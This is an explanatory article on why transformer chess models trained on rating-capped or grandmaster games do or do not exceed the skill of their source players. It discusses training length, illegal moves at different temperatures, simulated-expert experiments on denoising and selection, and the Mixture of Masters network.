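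Network size and having to play without seeing the board don't by themselves hold a network to the ChessFormers' level. Frisoni and colleagues further trained the three ChessFormers and Karvonen's 16-layer model on grandmaster games. All four networks have about 50 million parameters and read only PGN. The resulting players were slightly stronger when they started from a ChessFormer with a higher cap, and those that started from Karvonen's model were much stronger.

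Unlike the ChessFormers, Karvonen's model trained on games with no rating cap. It also trained on 60 billion characters, almost five times as many as they did. Either difference could explain its advantage, so the ChessFormers may have had too little training. According to their published settings, the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, was due to decline over 400,000 steps, but training stopped after 100,000, when the rate would have fallen by only about 13%. Networks usually improve as the learning rate approaches its minimum, so longer training would probably have helped.

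In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues write that their main inspiration was Maia 1, which trained only on players rated 1100 to 1200 and consistently reaches about 1500. Maia takes the board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from the moves. Its rating suggests that a model trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 may reach roughly 1500 by removing their scattered errors. This could explain the ratings of the 1000-capped and 1300-capped ChessFormers without assuming any ceiling. It doesn't explain why the corpus with stronger players produced no clear improvement.

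The published results don't show whether lower diversity or a shared ceiling kept the 1500-capped model from exceeding 1500. Researchers could train that model for longer, or train a larger network on the same games. If either version clearly exceeded 1500, the original failure would have come from the network or its training. To test diversity, they could keep the cap fixed and compare models trained on groups of players whose errors overlap to different degrees.

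### Illegal moves and the five attempts

Low temperature probably also raises a model's rating slightly by preventing illegal moves, but the effect should be small in this test because a model sampling at temperature 1 gets five attempts to produce a legal move. If 10% of its attempts in a position are illegal, all five fail once in 100,000 times. If 50% are illegal, all five fail, and the model loses, about 3% of the time.

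At a temperature of 0.001, the extra attempts are almost useless because the model nearly always produces the same text. Suppose one illegal move has a probability of 40% and two legal moves have 30% each. If we ignore that the model writes moves character by character, it would lose about 1% of the time at temperature 1 and almost every time near zero. The rule therefore gives more protection at temperature 1, so a drop in illegal moves probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Illegal moves may matter more at 1.5, where a model could often produce text that isn't a move.

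The 2.15-point gain in winning chance also suggests better choices among legal moves. Stockfish can evaluate a position only after a legal move, so the gain presumably excludes illegal ones.

Illegal moves could still contribute to the ceiling. The five best grandmaster models of Frisoni and colleagues used greedy decoding and had no second attempt after an illegal move. Restricting them to legal moves improved their play by the equivalent of about 110 Elo points. Illegal moves may weaken the ChessFormers by a similar amount at their lowest temperature.

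Zhang and colleagues did not use probes to read the board from their models. Playing at a rating near 1500 requires a fair amount of tracking of the board, but the rating doesn't show whether models trained on weak players track it better or worse than models trained on strong ones.

### Simulated experts with controlled errors

In chess records, the players' skill, the variety of their moves and the positions they reach all change together. Abreu and colleagues used simulated experts to vary these separately. They distinguish three ways in which a model can outperform its sources:

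- **Denoising:** experts answer the same questions and make different errors, which a vote cancels out.
- **Selection:** experts know different subjects and write more about what they know, so most of the text on a subject comes from well-informed sources.
- **Generalisation:** no expert knows the answer, but the model can work it out by combining what several experts know.

Their set of fictional facts has about 54,500 entries, which connect some 25,000 people, places and other entities. Abreu and colleagues took the structure from real data and had a language model invent the names, so a pretrained model could not have already learned the answers. Each of an expert's wrong beliefs replaced the correct entity with another of the same type, such as one country with another. The experts' "writing" consisted of short paragraphs, each made up of simple sentences about one entity. Abreu and colleagues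 then trained language models on these paragraphs and had them complete facts.

The denoising experiment changed only the number of experts, keeping every expert equally accurate and the total number of paragraphs at 10 million. Adding experts spread the errors more evenly and raised the model's accuracy under greedy decoding. This is much cleaner evidence that diversity helps than the chess entropies, because the experts' accuracy stayed the same as diversity changed.

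The simulation does not show that chess players' errors are diverse enough, because it made each expert's errors independent, whereas real players share some blunders. Each ChessFormer corpus already contains a very large number of players, so adding more would help little if they made the same mistakes.

For selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different accuracy in each cluster. If s is an expert's accuracy in a cluster, the expert includes a fact from it with probability

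αs + (1 − α)

The setting α controls how closely experts keep to their own subjects. Suppose an expert is 90% accurate in one cluster and 10% accurate in another. With α = 1, the expert includes facts from the two clusters with probabilities of 90% and 10%. With α = 0.8, the probabilities rise to 92% and 28%, which adds much more misinformation to the corpus.

With enough experts, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as α approached 1. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a solution for when non-experts share a misconception, but the experts' errors appear to have been independent here too, so both selection and denoising may have contributed to the result.

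New combinations of facts improved generalisation more than new wording did. Accuracy on questions that combined two experts' knowledge rose steadily with the number of training examples that joined two facts. Describing the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, while rephrasing the joined examples made no difference. For chess, the closest equivalent would probably be a wider range of positions in which the same tactical ideas occur together.

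### Models of single grandmasters

Each ChessFormer learned from many weak players. Frisoni and colleagues instead made ten copies of Karvonen's model and trained each on the games of a single grandmaster, counting only the grandmaster's moves in the training error. The ten collections held between about 1,200 and 11,000 games each, and the average rating was 2817.

Before this training, Karvonen's model scored 54.1% against Stockfish level 0. Afterward, the ten copies scored between 57.8% and 65.6%, an improvement of roughly 26 to 84 Elo points. The grandmasters whose games they trained on were more than 1,000 points stronger than the average player in Karvonen's corpus, so the strength of the players was not the main limit on these networks. The extra training was short, and the weakest copies had the fewest games, so more grandmaster games might have helped. Still, the small improvement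 supports the idea that a network's own mistakes can keep its play well below the level of its corpus.

The copies learned only slightly different styles. On games that none of the copies had seen in training, each grandmaster's own copy predicted that player's moves about 1.7 percentage points more often, on average, than the other nine copies. For one of the ten grandmasters, the other copies did slightly better.

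Frisoni and colleagues then combined the five best copies into one network, Mixture of Masters. In each layer, a small component called a router weights the five copies based on the current game, and the network uses only the top two. This is closer to selecting copies than to having them vote on moves. The combined network scored 15 points higher than Karvonen's original model, compared with 11.5 for the best single copy. Using more than two copies at a time lowered the score.

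The combined network has 185 million parameters, against 51 million for a single copy, so its size could explain the improvement. To check this, Frisoni and colleagues built three more networks with the same design but trained the copies on random mixtures of the grandmasters' games. These networks were weaker than Mixture of Masters, so Frisoni and colleagues conclude that specialising in individual players improves play.

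Combining the grandmasters seems to have helped mostly by reducing illegal moves, with little improvement in the choice among legal ones. When illegal moves were possible, the combined network scored 69.7% and its five components averaged 64.1%. When only legal moves were allowed, the scores were 78.1% and 77.1%, and the best single component reached 79.0%.
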